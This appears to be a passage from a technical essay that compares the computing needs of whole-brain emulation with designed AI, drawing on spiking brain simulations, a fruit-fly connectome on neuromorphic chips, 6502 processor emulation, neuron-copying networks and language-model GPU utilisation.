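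CerebroSim has as many neurons as a person, but its individual connections weren't copied from anyone's brain. Feng and colleagues divided brain scans into about 20,000 small volumes and assigned neurons to each in proportion to its grey matter. Volumes in the cortex hold almost 900,000 neurons on average. Diffusion imaging, a form of MRI that traces bundles of nerve fibres, set the probability that neurons in one volume connect to those in another. The program then drew the individual connections at random, along with their strengths and delays. A different random seed would produce a brain with the same statistics but different wiring. If memories depend on which neurons connect and how strongly, the model doesn't contain any person's memories.

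The model also has no plasticity. Feng and colleagues left it out on the grounds that biologists do not yet know enough to set its parameters across a whole brain.

Their evidence that the model behaves like a brain is also limited. They plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons under epileptic and healthy settings, and found more irregular and clustered firing in the epileptic version. They acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and fMRI, which measures changes in blood flow that accompany brain activity.

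None of the human-scale runs reproduces a person's mind, so we can't infer an emulation's speed from theirs. Their hardware can be treated as a rough minimum for an emulation made of simple neurons, since a real one would also need measured wiring and learning. Better software could lower that minimum, and software is still improving quickly. For example, Golosio and colleagues made the macaque model more than ten times faster to build by moving construction onto the GPUs, although the model then ran at about the same speed as before.

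### Where the time goes

The Digital Brain's figures show that arithmetic takes up little of a run's time. At 40 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, the top of the range for a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, and 10 FLOP for each spike that reaches a synapse, one second of brain time needs about 7 × 10^15 FLOP. If each of the 14,012 GPUs did 10^13 FLOP/s, roughly an eighth of what Byrnes's gaming card can do, together they would finish in a twentieth of a second. The run took 65 seconds, about 1,300 times as long.

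Feng and colleagues describe in unusual detail what takes up CerebroSim's running time. The program runs as about 295,000 processes, 16 on each node, and each process simulates about 290,000 neurons. At every time step, a process updates the voltages of all its neurons. This is regular arithmetic on data stored in order, and ordinary processors do it well.

The difficulty starts when neurons fire, because their targets may be anywhere in the machine. Only a few neurons fire in any one step, but a broadcast of spikes goes to an average of 18,984 other processes, and the average message contains 357 bytes. Network links typically approach full speed only with packets of about 4 to 8 kilobytes. Measured against 8 kilobytes, a 357-byte message would use about 4.4% of the link's bandwidth.

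CerebroSim therefore bundles messages that are going the same way and passes each bundle from process to process, dropping off spikes along the route. Signals take time to travel along nerve fibres, and the average message is not due for 76 time steps, so the network can carry it while the processors do other work. The new method improved the program's overall performance by 59% to 262% compared with standard communication routines, in which every process receives all the spikes and discards those it does not need.

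When a spike arrives, the receiving process looks up the neuron that sent it, finds that neuron's synapses and adds the strength of each to the input of its target. The synapses are stored together in memory, but their targets are scattered, so the processor has to access a different part of memory for each one. Each access involves very little arithmetic, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data.

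Processors normally shorten such waits by fetching data before the program asks for it. Feng and colleagues found that this helped most when the program fetched only the next synapse. Fetching further ahead helped less because few synapses are active at once, so much of the extra data went unused.

Two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) can also conflict when they try to update the same neuron. The usual solution is to make one thread wait for the other. In CerebroSim, each neuron belongs to a single thread, and every thread scans all the incoming spikes for the ones that affect its own neurons. The scanning adds work, but no thread has to wait.

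The last problem is storage. Each of LineShine's nodes has 64 gigabytes of fast memory, which comes to about 12 bytes for each of CerebroSim's 100 trillion synapses. The nodes also have eight times as much slower memory. Feng and colleagues save space by not storing most synapses. The program originally drew each neuron's connections from a random number generator, so whenever that neuron fires, the program can restart the generator from the same seed, recreate the connections, use them and discard them. In a test on 144 nodes, a more compact index reduced memory use to 65% of the starting figure, and recreating the synapses reduced it further to 21.8%. The extra computation had a negligible effect on the running time, as one would expect on a machine that spends much of its time waiting.

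An emulation could not use this trick, because no random seed will reproduce a particular person's synapses, and learning would change them anyway. By these figures, the same number of synapses would take about three times as much memory without the trick, not counting the additional data that plasticity requires.

All this waiting shows up in the utilisation, the share of peak arithmetic speed that a program achieves. Each LineShine node can perform 120.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so the peak for the nodes in the run is

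18,432 × 120.6 × 10^12 ≈ 2.22 × 10^18 FLOP/s

CerebroSim sustained 24.44 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about 1.1% of the machine's peak. The same machine reaches about 80% of its peak on Linpack, a benchmark that solves a large, dense set of equations, according to Maruccia. Linpack is close to an ideal case. Designed AI also consists largely of dense arithmetic, though it may not do as well.

CerebroSim's 1.1% utilisation of LineShine means that anyone who chose a machine for a simple spiking model from the operation count alone could end up with one about a hundred times too small. It does not imply that a better program could run 90 times faster on LineShine, because memory may already be working about as fast as it can, and the integer arithmetic that recreates synapses probably does not count towards the FLOP figure.

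Detailed neuron models should suit conventional hardware better than single-point models, because the extra detail adds arithmetic that such hardware handles fairly well. Golosio and colleagues point out that communication is the main bottleneck for large networks of single-point neurons, while models with many compartments give processors many equations to solve in parallel. But this advantage seems unlikely to make up for the added work, given how much computing the mouse cortex simulation took.

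Adding processors speeds up a simulation only up to a point. When Feng and colleagues went from 4,608 nodes to 18,432 with the whole-brain model, they got 94% of the ideal speed-up. With a model of half a brain on 18,432 nodes, the figure dropped to 71%, because each node no longer had enough computation to fill the time that messages took to travel. Small networks reach this limit much sooner. *Constructive community race* (2025) notes that a standard test model of a patch of cortex is too small to make use of the thousands of GPUs in a modern data centre. Someone who hopes to run an emulated person much faster than real time may therefore not get ten times the speed from ten times the hardware.

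### A whole fly brain

The fruit fly's brain is small enough to simulate on an ordinary computer, and a map of its connections, called FlyWire, covers about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a model with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They merged all the synapses between any two neurons into one connection, which left about 15 million, and gave every connection a fixed strength and the same delay of 1.8 milliseconds. The neurons are as simple as CerebroSim's, but the wiring comes from a real brain, so in this respect the fly model is closer to an emulation than any of the human-scale runs.

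Even this small model is slow in standard software. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) timed it in an experiment that stimulates about 20 sugar-sensing neurons and follows the activity they set off. Simulating one second of fly time took 4.4 seconds with Brian 2, a widely used simulator. At 7 FLOP per neuron per time step, updating all the neurons for that second needs only about 10^10 FLOP, which a gaming graphics card could in principle do in a fraction of a millisecond.

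Wang and colleagues then moved the model to Loihi 2, an experimental neuromorphic chip from Intel, meaning one that borrows some of the brain's organisation. Each of its 120 small cores has its own memory beside its circuits, so the cores don't have to wait on a large central memory. They communicate by sending short spike messages, which the chip handles efficiently.

The fly's wiring was hard to fit into the cores' small memories. Most neurons have a modest number of inputs, but one has 10,356. If each core held the same number of neurons, some cores would run out of memory while others stayed nearly empty, so Wang and colleagues divided the neurons according to the memory they needed. They also let inputs of equal strength to the same neuron share a single entry, which reduced the most entries any neuron needed from 10,356 to 165. The whole brain then fitted on 12 chips. They had to cap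 the most extreme 0.007% of connection strengths. This and a change in how they delivered the stimulus slightly altered some neurons' firing rates.

Sharing entries works only because the strengths are fixed. If every synapse learned separately, inputs that began with the same strength would come to differ and need separate entries. CerebroSim's method of recreating synapses also depends on fixed strengths, so on both kinds of hardware the researchers saved memory by leaving out learning.

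The chips simulated a second of the sugar experiment in 54 milliseconds, much faster than a living fly. Wang and colleagues also tested other activity levels by making every neuron fire at a chosen average rate.

| Average spikes per neuron per second | Brian 2 (seconds) | Loihi 2 (seconds) | Speed advantage of Loihi 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (sugar experiment) | 4.4 | 0.054 | 82 times |
| 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.19 | 54 times |
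| 2 | 10.2 | 0.46 | 22 times |
| 5 | 10.7 | 0.95 | 11 times |
| 40 | 14.0 | 5.8 | 2.4 times |

Brian 2 takes about as long when the neurons are nearly silent as when they are active, while Loihi 2's running time grows with the number of spikes, so its advantage is greatest when spikes are rare. At the rates typical of the human cortex, 0.5 to 4 spikes per second, Loihi 2 would be 10 to 55 times faster than Brian 2. Lengthening the time step to one millisecond made the chips even faster, about 350 times as fast as Brian 2 in the sugar experiment.

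The comparison somewhat overstates the chips' advantage, because Brian 2 is a general-purpose simulator, and another program that Wang and colleagues ran on conventional hardware took 2.7 seconds in the sugar experiment. They did not include a GPU version, and they compared running times rather than energy use. *FPGAFly* (2026) fits a fly wiring diagram of 166,700 neurons on another kind of chip, a single FPGA, whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture.

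### Neuromorphic chips and the "same hardware" condition

Wang and colleagues argue that realistic simulations of mammal brains will probably need neuromorphic hardware, but Loihi 2 is far from that scale. It held about 1.25 million merged connections per chip, and at that density 100 trillion synapses would need 80 million chips. Tighter packing would reduce that number, since the fly model used only 56% of the available memory on average, but adding learning would increase it.

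Better chips of this kind would reduce the time an emulation spends waiting for memory and messages, but not the number of operations in the model. If CerebroSim could use the full peak speed of a new machine that matched the LineShine nodes, it would run about 90 times faster, which would remove most of the disadvantage that a simple spiking model has on conventional hardware. But a human brain made of thousand-compartment neurons would still need about 100,000 times Carlsmith's figure for matching what the brain does. The speedup could exceed 90 times, because a specialised chip can leave out circuits it doesn't need and use the space for more of those it does. Loihi 2 does this partly by working with low-precision whole numbers, which suit the fly model's simple neurons but might not suit detailed ones.

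Specialised chips also complicate the condition that emulation and designed AI should run on the same hardware. If each ran on the hardware that suited it best, designed AI would lose some or all of the advantage it gets from the design of GPUs, but would still benefit from needing fewer operations. FLOP would then be a poor unit for comparing them, because delivering a spike on Loihi 2 is not equivalent to a multiplication on a GPU. Energy or money spent on the same task would be a better measure, but nobody can apply it until an emulation can do a task.

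Designed AI could also use neuromorphic hardware if artificial neural networks can work with sparse spikes, and Wang and colleagues cite many attempts to run such networks on these chips. Loihi 2 is still mainly a research chip, while data centres already contain thousands of GPUs. An emulation built in the near future would therefore have to run mostly on hardware designed for other programs.

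## Experiments on how much biological detail can be left out

The computing gap between emulation and designed AI is widest when the emulation simulates the finest biological detail, so the size of the gap depends heavily on how much of that detail can be left out. Researchers can test this by replacing a detailed model with a simpler one and measuring what changes. Nobody can do that with a whole mind yet, but programmers have done it with a computer chip whose design they already knew, and neuroscientists have done it with single neurons.

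### A chip whose design is known

The MOS 6502 was the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and it ran at 1 to 2 megahertz. The Visual6502 group dissolved the packaging of several chips, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the circuits. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, compare this to mapping a brain's wiring. The group identified 3,510 transistors in the photographs and inferred another 1,018 from the rest of the circuit. A simulation built from the map can run early video games while tracking every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

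Such a simulation is slow. Each time the chip's clock ticks, the program works out which wires change, which transistors those wires switch on or off, and which further wires then change, repeating these steps until the circuit settles. Wojtowicz (2015), in *Java Based Transistor Level CPU Simulation Speedup Techniques*, found that this took 10 to 18 rounds for each half-cycle of the clock. Rewriting the program raised its speed from 0.9 to about 3.5 kilohertz. Steil reports that *perfect6502* runs at about 33 kilohertz on a high-end processor from 2020, one thirtieth of the speed of a 1-megahertz chip.

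Ordinary emulators ignore the transistors. They store the contents of the chip's few registers (its small internal memories) and carry out each instruction directly, so when a game adds two numbers, the emulator simply adds them. beebjit, an emulator of a British home computer, goes further and translates whole blocks of 6502 instructions into instructions for the machine it runs on. Its programmer, scarybeasts, in *beebjit*, reports effective speeds well over 10 gigahertz in some tests and about 3 gigahertz for a typical game at full accuracy. The ratio is

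3 × 10^9 ÷ 3.3 × 10^4 ≈ 90,000

The two programs ran on different machines and did different work, so the gap between them is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Clever translation is not the main reason for the gap. In a message to a mailing list about old computers, John (2006) quoted a benchmark in which desktop machines of the time emulated a 6502 at 100 to 400 megahertz. That is at least 3,000 times faster than Steil's program, even though the computers were 14 years older.

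| What the program reproduces | Program | Simulated clock speed |
|---|---|---|
| Every transistor | First version in C, 2010 | 1 kHz |
| Every transistor | Wojtowicz, 2015 | 3.2 to 3.5 kHz |
| Every transistor | Steil, 2020 | 33 kHz |
| Mostly logic gates | Verilator model, about 2011 | 4 kHz |
| Each instruction | Benchmark quoted by John, 2006 | 100 to 400 MHz |
| Blocks of instructions | beebjit, typical game | 3 GHz |

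The 1 and 4 kilohertz figures come from NESdev Wiki's *6502*, which also describes an FPGA version that ran at the chip's full speed. Specialised hardware can therefore recover much of the lost speed, as neuromorphic chips do for spiking models. In ordinary software, replacing most of the transistors with logic gates made the simulation only about four times faster than the first C version. The large saving came from reproducing the chip's behaviour without simulating its circuit.

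How much accuracy an emulator can give up depends on the software it has to run. The programmer floooh (2019) explains in *cycle stepped 6502* that an arcade machine's emulator can take many shortcuts because it only has to run one game. Home computers are harder to emulate because hobbyists have written programs that exploit the hardware's quirks. On the Amstrad CPC, for example, a program can change the video settings halfway through drawing a line, and an emulator that makes the change a few clock cycles late may garble the picture. A brain is probably more like a home computer, since nobody knows all the quirks that its memories and skills depend on.

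The slow simulation is still useful to people who write fast emulators. floooh runs the two side by side and compares their states after every clock cycle, which reveals errors that might not appear in a game for hours. Brain modellers could similarly use a detailed model of a small circuit to check a model that needs less computing, before running the latter at full scale.

### Neuroscience methods applied to the chip

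People can write a fast emulator for the 6502 processor because they know what each instruction should do. Jonas and Kording asked whether standard neuroscience methods could have supplied that knowledge. Their experiment was far easier than any on a brain, because they had the complete wiring and could record or disable any transistor. They simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the games as three behaviours of an animal.

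One test disabled each transistor in turn, by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the machine still drew the first frame of each game. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of 1,565 others made no difference. Another 186 each stopped only one game when disabled. These transistors only take part in general operations such as addition, so a researcher who concluded from this result that the chip has a Donkey Kong transistor would be wrong.

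The other methods had similar problems. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel, although none directly controlled it. A statistical test of which parts influence one another found some real connections, but missed the obvious influence of the accumulator, the register that holds results, on the other registers. Another method summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns. It picked out the clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real features of the chip, but they provide far too little information to write an emulator.

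Jonas and Kording conclude that such methods may fall short no matter how much data researchers collect. They also point out that a brain is not a processor and that they simulated the games only as they started up. Better theories would have helped, because someone who already knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one.

The study supports emulation in one way, because the wiring map was enough to run the chip without anyone working out its design from the data. But a team with only the map would have been limited to 33 kilohertz.

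The transistor experiment also suggests that tests can overstate how much can be left out. About 45% of the transistors appeared unnecessary, but Jonas and Kording disabled them one at a time and looked only at the first frame. A chip with all 1,565 of these transistors disabled would very probably fail. Someone who simplified an emulated brain and checked it with a short conversation could likewise wrongly conclude that the missing detail was unnecessary.

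### Copying a single cortical neuron

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London trained artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large cortical neuron with long branches. They sent the model varied patterns of spikes, recorded its responses, and trained the networks to predict those responses from the same input, millisecond by millisecond. The experiment measures how well the networks can stand in for the detailed model, but doesn't test whether that model matches a living cell.

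The preprint's network had seven layers. Each had 128 units, according to Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power*, for a total of 896. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) gives a range of five to eight layers for the version published a year after the preprint. Beniaguev and colleagues found that, about 99% of the time, the network predicted a higher chance of firing for a millisecond with a spike than for one without. Simply counting correct predictions would have been misleading, because a cell that fires once a second is silent for 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds, so a network that always predicted silence would be right 99.9% of the time.

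A single network unit was enough to match an integrate-and-fire neuron. Much of the difference between that neuron and the detailed cell model comes from NMDA receptors, channels at synapses that pass much more current if the branch is already excited. Several inputs close together on a branch can therefore set off a local spike that none of them would cause alone. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the cell model, a network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) could match it.

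The number of layers needed depends on how exact the copy has to be. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that the accuracy of the original networks had almost stopped improving at four layers. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel found in 2003 that two layers could predict a pyramidal neuron's output, but studies of that period predicted a cell's average firing rate, while Beniaguev and colleagues tried to predict the timing of each spike. If the brain relies mainly on firing rates, much of the larger network reproduces timing that doesn't affect the mind.

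### What the copy costs to run

The seven-layer network has 9.2 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. If it uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, a single neuron takes

2 × 9.2 million ≈ 18 million FLOP per millisecond

A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4 to 40 FLOP. Copies of all 86 billion neurons in the brain would need about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP/s, over a million times Carlsmith's figure of 10^15. But most of those neurons are in the cerebellum and are much smaller than a pyramidal cell. Copies of only the 16 billion in the cortex would need 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, and a program that skipped silent synapses would need even less.

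These totals do not measure how much computing a neuron does. The network in *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* had only four layers but 31 million parameters, mostly because it divided time into steps of 0.2 milliseconds where the original used one millisecond. Describing the cell's input in finer steps took more parameters, although the cell was no more complicated. Training also finds a network that works, which is not necessarily the smallest one.

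The copies can still run much faster than the models they replace. A forum summary of the preprint *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* puts the speed-up at about 2,000 times. A copy needs 18 million FLOP per millisecond, close to the 26 million per neuron in the mouse cortex simulation run on Fugaku, so most of the speed-up seems to come from how well the arithmetic suits the hardware. The copy replaces many small, dependent equations with large blocks of multiplication, which GPUs do best.

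Oláh, Pedersen and Rowan (2022), in *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, compared several kinds of artificial network as substitutes for detailed neurons in circuit simulations, and reported that large simulations ran orders of magnitude faster. Davison and Appukuttan (2022), in *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry*, think such networks could make large neuron-level models efficient to simulate. The substitution could reduce the time an emulation loses to poorly suited hardware, and it doesn't require understanding what the circuit is for.

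But substituting neurons one at a time resembles replacing the 6502's transistors with logic gates. It leaves the number of parts and the signals between them unchanged, so even if each substitute took no computing, the emulation would still have 100 trillion synapses to store and read. A reduction in computing like the one from Steil's program to beebjit would require replacing whole circuits with programs that do the same job.

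### Models built from wiring diagrams

Another kind of experiment, which includes the fly model described earlier, keeps the connections between neurons but leaves out most other differences between them. If everything a fly brain does depended on the details of each cell, such a model should produce nonsense.

Zanichelli and colleagues report that whole-brain fly models reproduce the known dynamics of certain circuits, and that models of the roundworm *C. elegans*, given simulated bodies, reproduce specific behaviours. This is good evidence that wiring alone determines a fair amount of what a small nervous system does. However, researchers already understood these circuits and behaviours fairly well, and models with fixed connections can't show whether learning would survive the same simplification.

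Wiring also leaves a lot undetermined. The electron microscope images used to trace connections show little about which chemicals a synapse uses or which receptors and ion channels a cell has. Modellers can try to fill the gaps by adjusting the model until it matches recorded activity, but Zanichelli and colleagues warn that many different settings can fit the same recordings. They recommend experiments that switch particular neurons on or off, because two models that produce the same ordinary activity may respond differently when this is done. Very few datasets contain both the wiring and the activity of the same animal. No one has recorded individual spikes from over 90% of an animal's neurons at once in any species.

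The first standard benchmarks now test how well models predict future brain activity from both past activity and wiring. High scores will need careful interpretation, because a model can predict well without wiring data, as the network trained on mouse visual cortex does. Wiring matters more for predicting what happens after damage, learning or other changes outside the training data, which an emulated person would encounter every day.

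### Whether the complexity does useful work

The results on single neurons could mean that brains are harder to emulate than simple models imply. If a pyramidal cell performs a computation that takes hundreds of artificial units to match, an emulation that replaces the cell with one integrate-and-fire neuron loses that computation.

Human neurons may be even more complicated. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a 2025 review, describes models in which a human neuron from the upper cortex can produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat neuron. The branches of some human neurons also produce calcium spikes that are largest when the input just reaches the threshold and weaker when the input is stronger. Such a branch can compute "exclusive or", which means responding to either of two inputs but not to both together.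 A single traditional unit, which only adds up its inputs and applies a threshold, cannot do this.

The other reading is that the size of the network shows how hard the cell is to copy, but is weak evidence of how much of the cell's behaviour the brain uses. An exact copy of the voltages inside one 6502 transistor might also need a large network, even though the chip uses the transistor only as a switch. Byrnes tends towards this reading in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He compares neurons and silicon chips to processors with different instruction sets, which can run the same high-level algorithm but carry it out in different ways. If so, a designed system would need the algorithm but not the neuron's way of running it.

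Moldwin and Segev (2020), in *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, trained a detailed model of a layer 5 cell to sort up to 2,000 patterns into two groups. They used the learning rule for a perceptron, one of the simplest artificial neurons. The detailed model did about as well as the perceptron, so its extra biological detail gave it no clear advantage on this task. But the rule was designed for a simple unit, and a rule that used the cell's branches might have done better.

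Designed systems have also produced brain-like activity without any of this biology. In *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* (2025), the internal activity of networks trained only to recognise speech predicted the firing of neurons in the auditory cortex of squirrel monkeys. The networks did better than a standard model based on sound frequencies at most recording sites, and at some sites they accounted for nearly all the variation that any model could explain. They predicted spike counts in intervals as short as 20 milliseconds, which is far coarser than the timing Beniaguev and colleagues tried to match. The result is therefore consistent with a brain that mainly uses firing rates, but it can't rule out that precise spike timing carries important information.

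The number of simple units needed to do a human pyramidal neuron's useful work could easily lie between the single unit used in most artificial networks and the 896 used to copy the rat-like model cell. If that work consists of 25 branches each making a simple decision and a cell body combining the results, 26 units might be enough, about 3% of the 896. Nobody has measured this number, but it is probably more relevant to designed AI than the number needed to copy the cell.

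A direct test would be to train networks of detailed neurons and networks of simple neurons on the same tasks, with the same total arithmetic, and compare their performance. If the detailed networks performed better, designers of purpose-built AI would have a reason to adopt some of that detail; otherwise, they could leave it out.

An emulation might have to keep the detail even then. Its connection strengths developed alongside the complicated neurons of a particular brain and may not work with simple ones. Engineers could retrain the simplified network until it performed well again, but this might change memories and habits, and people disagree about whether the result would still be the same person. Designed AI has no original to preserve, so the same experiment could justify leaving out the detail in designed AI but not in an emulation.

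Testing what an emulation can leave out requires an accurate emulation first. Zanichelli and colleagues propose collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish larvae and flies, then using models to find out which details matter. Researchers could remove one process at a time from an emulation, without retraining it, and check a wide range of behaviour, including learning. The answer for the fly would then be measured rather than guessed, though it might not hold for people, particularly if human neurons do more computation in their branches.

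## Measurements of designed AI on the same kinds of machine

Engineers constantly measure how fast designed AI runs, often on the same kinds of GPU that have run brain models. They know roughly how much arithmetic a language model needs for each word, what fraction of a chip's top speed it reaches, and how much computing its training took. The comparison therefore uses measurements for designed AI but still only calculations for emulation.

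### Why language models suit GPUs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, the program passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a large grid of stored numbers, called weights or parameters. Every weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. The program reads the weights in a fixed order, so it can fetch the next ones before it needs them. In a spiking model like CerebroSim, the synapses needed next depend on which neurons fire, so the program can't identify them in advance.

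Even so, a GPU can multiply weights much faster than its memory can supply them. Engineers get around this by batching, which means serving many users at once. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, with one GPU and short texts:

time per token = the larger of (p × N) / B and (2 × N × b) / C

Here N is the number of parameters, p is the number of bytes per parameter, and b is the number of users in the batch. B is the number of bytes the memory supplies per second, and C is the GPU's speed in FLOP/s. The first term is the time spent reading the weights, and the second is the time spent on arithmetic. The GPU does both at once, so the total time is the longer of the two.

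The gaming card from Byrnes's example can read 10^12 bytes and perform 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP each second. If it runs a model with 8 billion 2-byte parameters, reading all the weights takes 16 milliseconds, but the arithmetic to produce one token for one user takes only 0.2 milliseconds, so the arithmetic circuits are idle about 99% of the time. If the card serves 83 users at once, it still reads each weight only once to produce a token for every user. The arithmetic then also takes 16 milliseconds, so the card produces 83 tokens in the time it would have needed for one.

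Data-centre chips need larger batches. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) puts the balance point of Nvidia's H200 at about 206 FLOP per byte read. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) calculates that a single layer with 2-byte weights performs one FLOP per byte for each text in the batch. An H200 would therefore need to process around 206 texts at once to keep its arithmetic circuits busy.

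The matrix circuits are also more efficient with batches. According to *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026), their basic operation on Nvidia's Hopper chips works on blocks of 64 rows. When a model writes for only a few users, it fills 1.6% to 12.5% of each block, and the rest is wasted.

Emulated people could not share memory reads like this. Each person would have different synapses, which would keep changing as that person learned, so reading one person's synapses would not help run anyone else. Copies of one person would start with identical synapses and could keep them identical if engineers switched plasticity off, but the copies would rarely need the same synapse at the same moment. A neuron that fires once a second is active in only one of every thousand 1-millisecond steps, so it would take about 200,000 copies for 206 of them to need its synapses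 in the same step. The program could instead read every synapse at every step, but it would lose the large savings of event-driven simulation.

Language models have a smaller version of this problem. To avoid repeating work, the program keeps a separate cache of intermediate results for each conversation. *PAPI* (2025) reports that with batches larger than 32, arithmetic limits the speed of the layers that use shared weights. Memory still limits the speed of attention, which reads the cache, at every batch size. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) calculates that for two small models, separate caches keep the number of FLOP per byte 5 to 22 times below what the GPUs need, however large the batch. Only conversations shorter than about 200 tokens would avoid this limit. Long conversations therefore make a language model behave a little more like an emulation, because more of the data the chip reads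 is useful to only one user.

Users can share one set of weights because the weights don't change while the model runs. If a designed system learned from each user by rewriting all its weights, it would need a separate set for every user and would lose most of the benefit of batching. Its developers could limit the loss by keeping each user's changes small and storing them separately. An emulation's builders couldn't do this if learning affects synapses throughout the brain.

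### How much of the machine designed AI uses

For language models, engineers usually calculate utilisation by multiplying tokens processed per second by the FLOP per token and dividing by the hardware's peak speed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for more than 40% in training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% on 128 Nvidia H100 GPUs, with each GPU averaging 558 × 10^12 FLOP/s out of a possible 989 × 10^12.

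Other training runs do much worse. Beam, an open-weight language model from the company Reflection, reached 21% when training ran steadily and 18% on average, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Part of the reason is probably that Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many groups of parameters but uses only a few of them for each token. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains that such a model needs many GPUs to hold all its parameters but gives each GPU relatively little arithmetic to do, so communication takes up more of the time.

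Beam's design still saves computing, because it uses only 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters for each token. A model of the same size that used all of them would need about 21 times as much arithmetic per token, so it would take more computing than Beam even at twice the utilisation. High utilisation shows that a program suits its machine, but the program may still be doing unnecessary work.

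Running a model usually gives lower utilisation than training one, especially when the model is writing. A model can read a prompt quickly because it processes all the tokens together, so it uses each weight it fetches many times. Writing is slower because each new token depends on the one before. Based on published benchmarks, *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) assumes utilisation of 45% for reading and 30% for writing on an H100.

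Those figures assume a well-run service. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) measured an audio model called Bagpiper on a single H100. The model produced 52.7 tokens per second in ordinary software that handled requests one at a time, and 5,694.5 with batching and better serving software. Utilisation rose from 0.096% to 9.95%.

| Program | Hardware | Utilisation |
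|---|---|---|
| Training, *Deep Ignorance* | 128 H100s | 56% |
| Training Beam | B300s | 18 to 21% |
| Reading a prompt (assumed typical value) | H100 | 45% |
| Writing text (assumed typical value) | H100 | 30% |
| Bagpiper, batched | One H100 | 9.95% |
| Bagpiper, one request at a time | One H100 | 0.096% |
| CerebroSim | 18,432 LineShine nodes | 1.1% |

Without batching, Bagpiper's utilisation was less than a tenth of CerebroSim's, so dense arithmetic alone doesn't give designed AI its advantage on GPUs. Some of Bagpiper's low utilisation came from its software, however, and a system serving a single user can do somewhat better. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model serving one user on an H100 achieved only 26.9% of the chip's peak memory speed, partly because the CPU that starts each operation couldn't keep up with the GPU.

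If designed AI typically runs at 10% to 30% of peak performance and a spiking brain model at about 1%, poorly suited hardware increases the emulation's disadvantage by a factor of 10 to 30. This estimate is rough because the machines differ and the 1% figure comes from one program. Neuromorphic chips might remove most of this added disadvantage.

### A worked comparison

Beam's arithmetic is easy to calculate because Reflection has published its size. At 50 tokens per second, which is much faster than people speak, it needs

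2 × 23.4 × 10^9 ≈ 4.7 × 10^10 FLOP per token

4.7 × 10^10 × 50 ≈ 2.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s

The simplest comparison is with the arithmetic needed to update every neuron in a human brain model in real time.

| Neuron model | FLOP/s for neurons alone | Multiple of Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 3.4 × 10^14 to 3.4 × 10^15 | 150 to 1,500 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 8.6 × 10^16 | 37,000 |
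| Hodgkin-Huxley, five compartments | 4.3 × 10^17 | 180,000 |

A larger language model narrows the gap. Mistral Large 4 uses 49 billion parameters for each token, so emulation needs about 70 to 700 times as much arithmetic with the simple neurons and 17,000 times as much with single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. Adding synapses widens the gap again. With 10^14 event-driven synapses, even the least demanding emulation needs nearly 600 times as much arithmetic as Beam.

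The difference in memory is at least as large. At one byte per parameter, Beam takes up about 0.5 terabytes, and hundreds of users can share one copy. An emulation with 10^14 synapses of 8 bytes each would take up 800 terabytes, which only one person could use.

These ratios compare systems with different outputs. Beam produces text and computer code, while an emulated person would also see, hear, control a body (real or simulated) and remember the day's events a year later. Carlsmith's functional estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is more than 400 times what Beam uses, so most of the gap for the simplest emulation would exist even if the emulation needed no more computing than that estimate. Either Beam does much less than a brain, or the functional estimates are far too high for the kind of work Beam does, or both are partly true.

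*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* tries to compare the computation that the cortex and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, use for similar work. Byrnes supposed that a tenth of the cortex does the kind of work GPT-3 does, and that one pass through GPT-3 corresponds to a thought lasting 0.3 seconds. At his figure of 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole cortex, that thought would take 3 × 10^12 FLOP. He estimated that GPT-3 uses a tenth as much, 3 × 10^11 FLOP. He meant this to cover both the forward pass that produces a prediction and the backward pass used for learning, but together they take about 6 FLOP per parameter, or 10^12 FLOP for GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. This reduces GPT-3's advantage to a factor of three. The result also depends on treating one token as one thought, which nobody can check.

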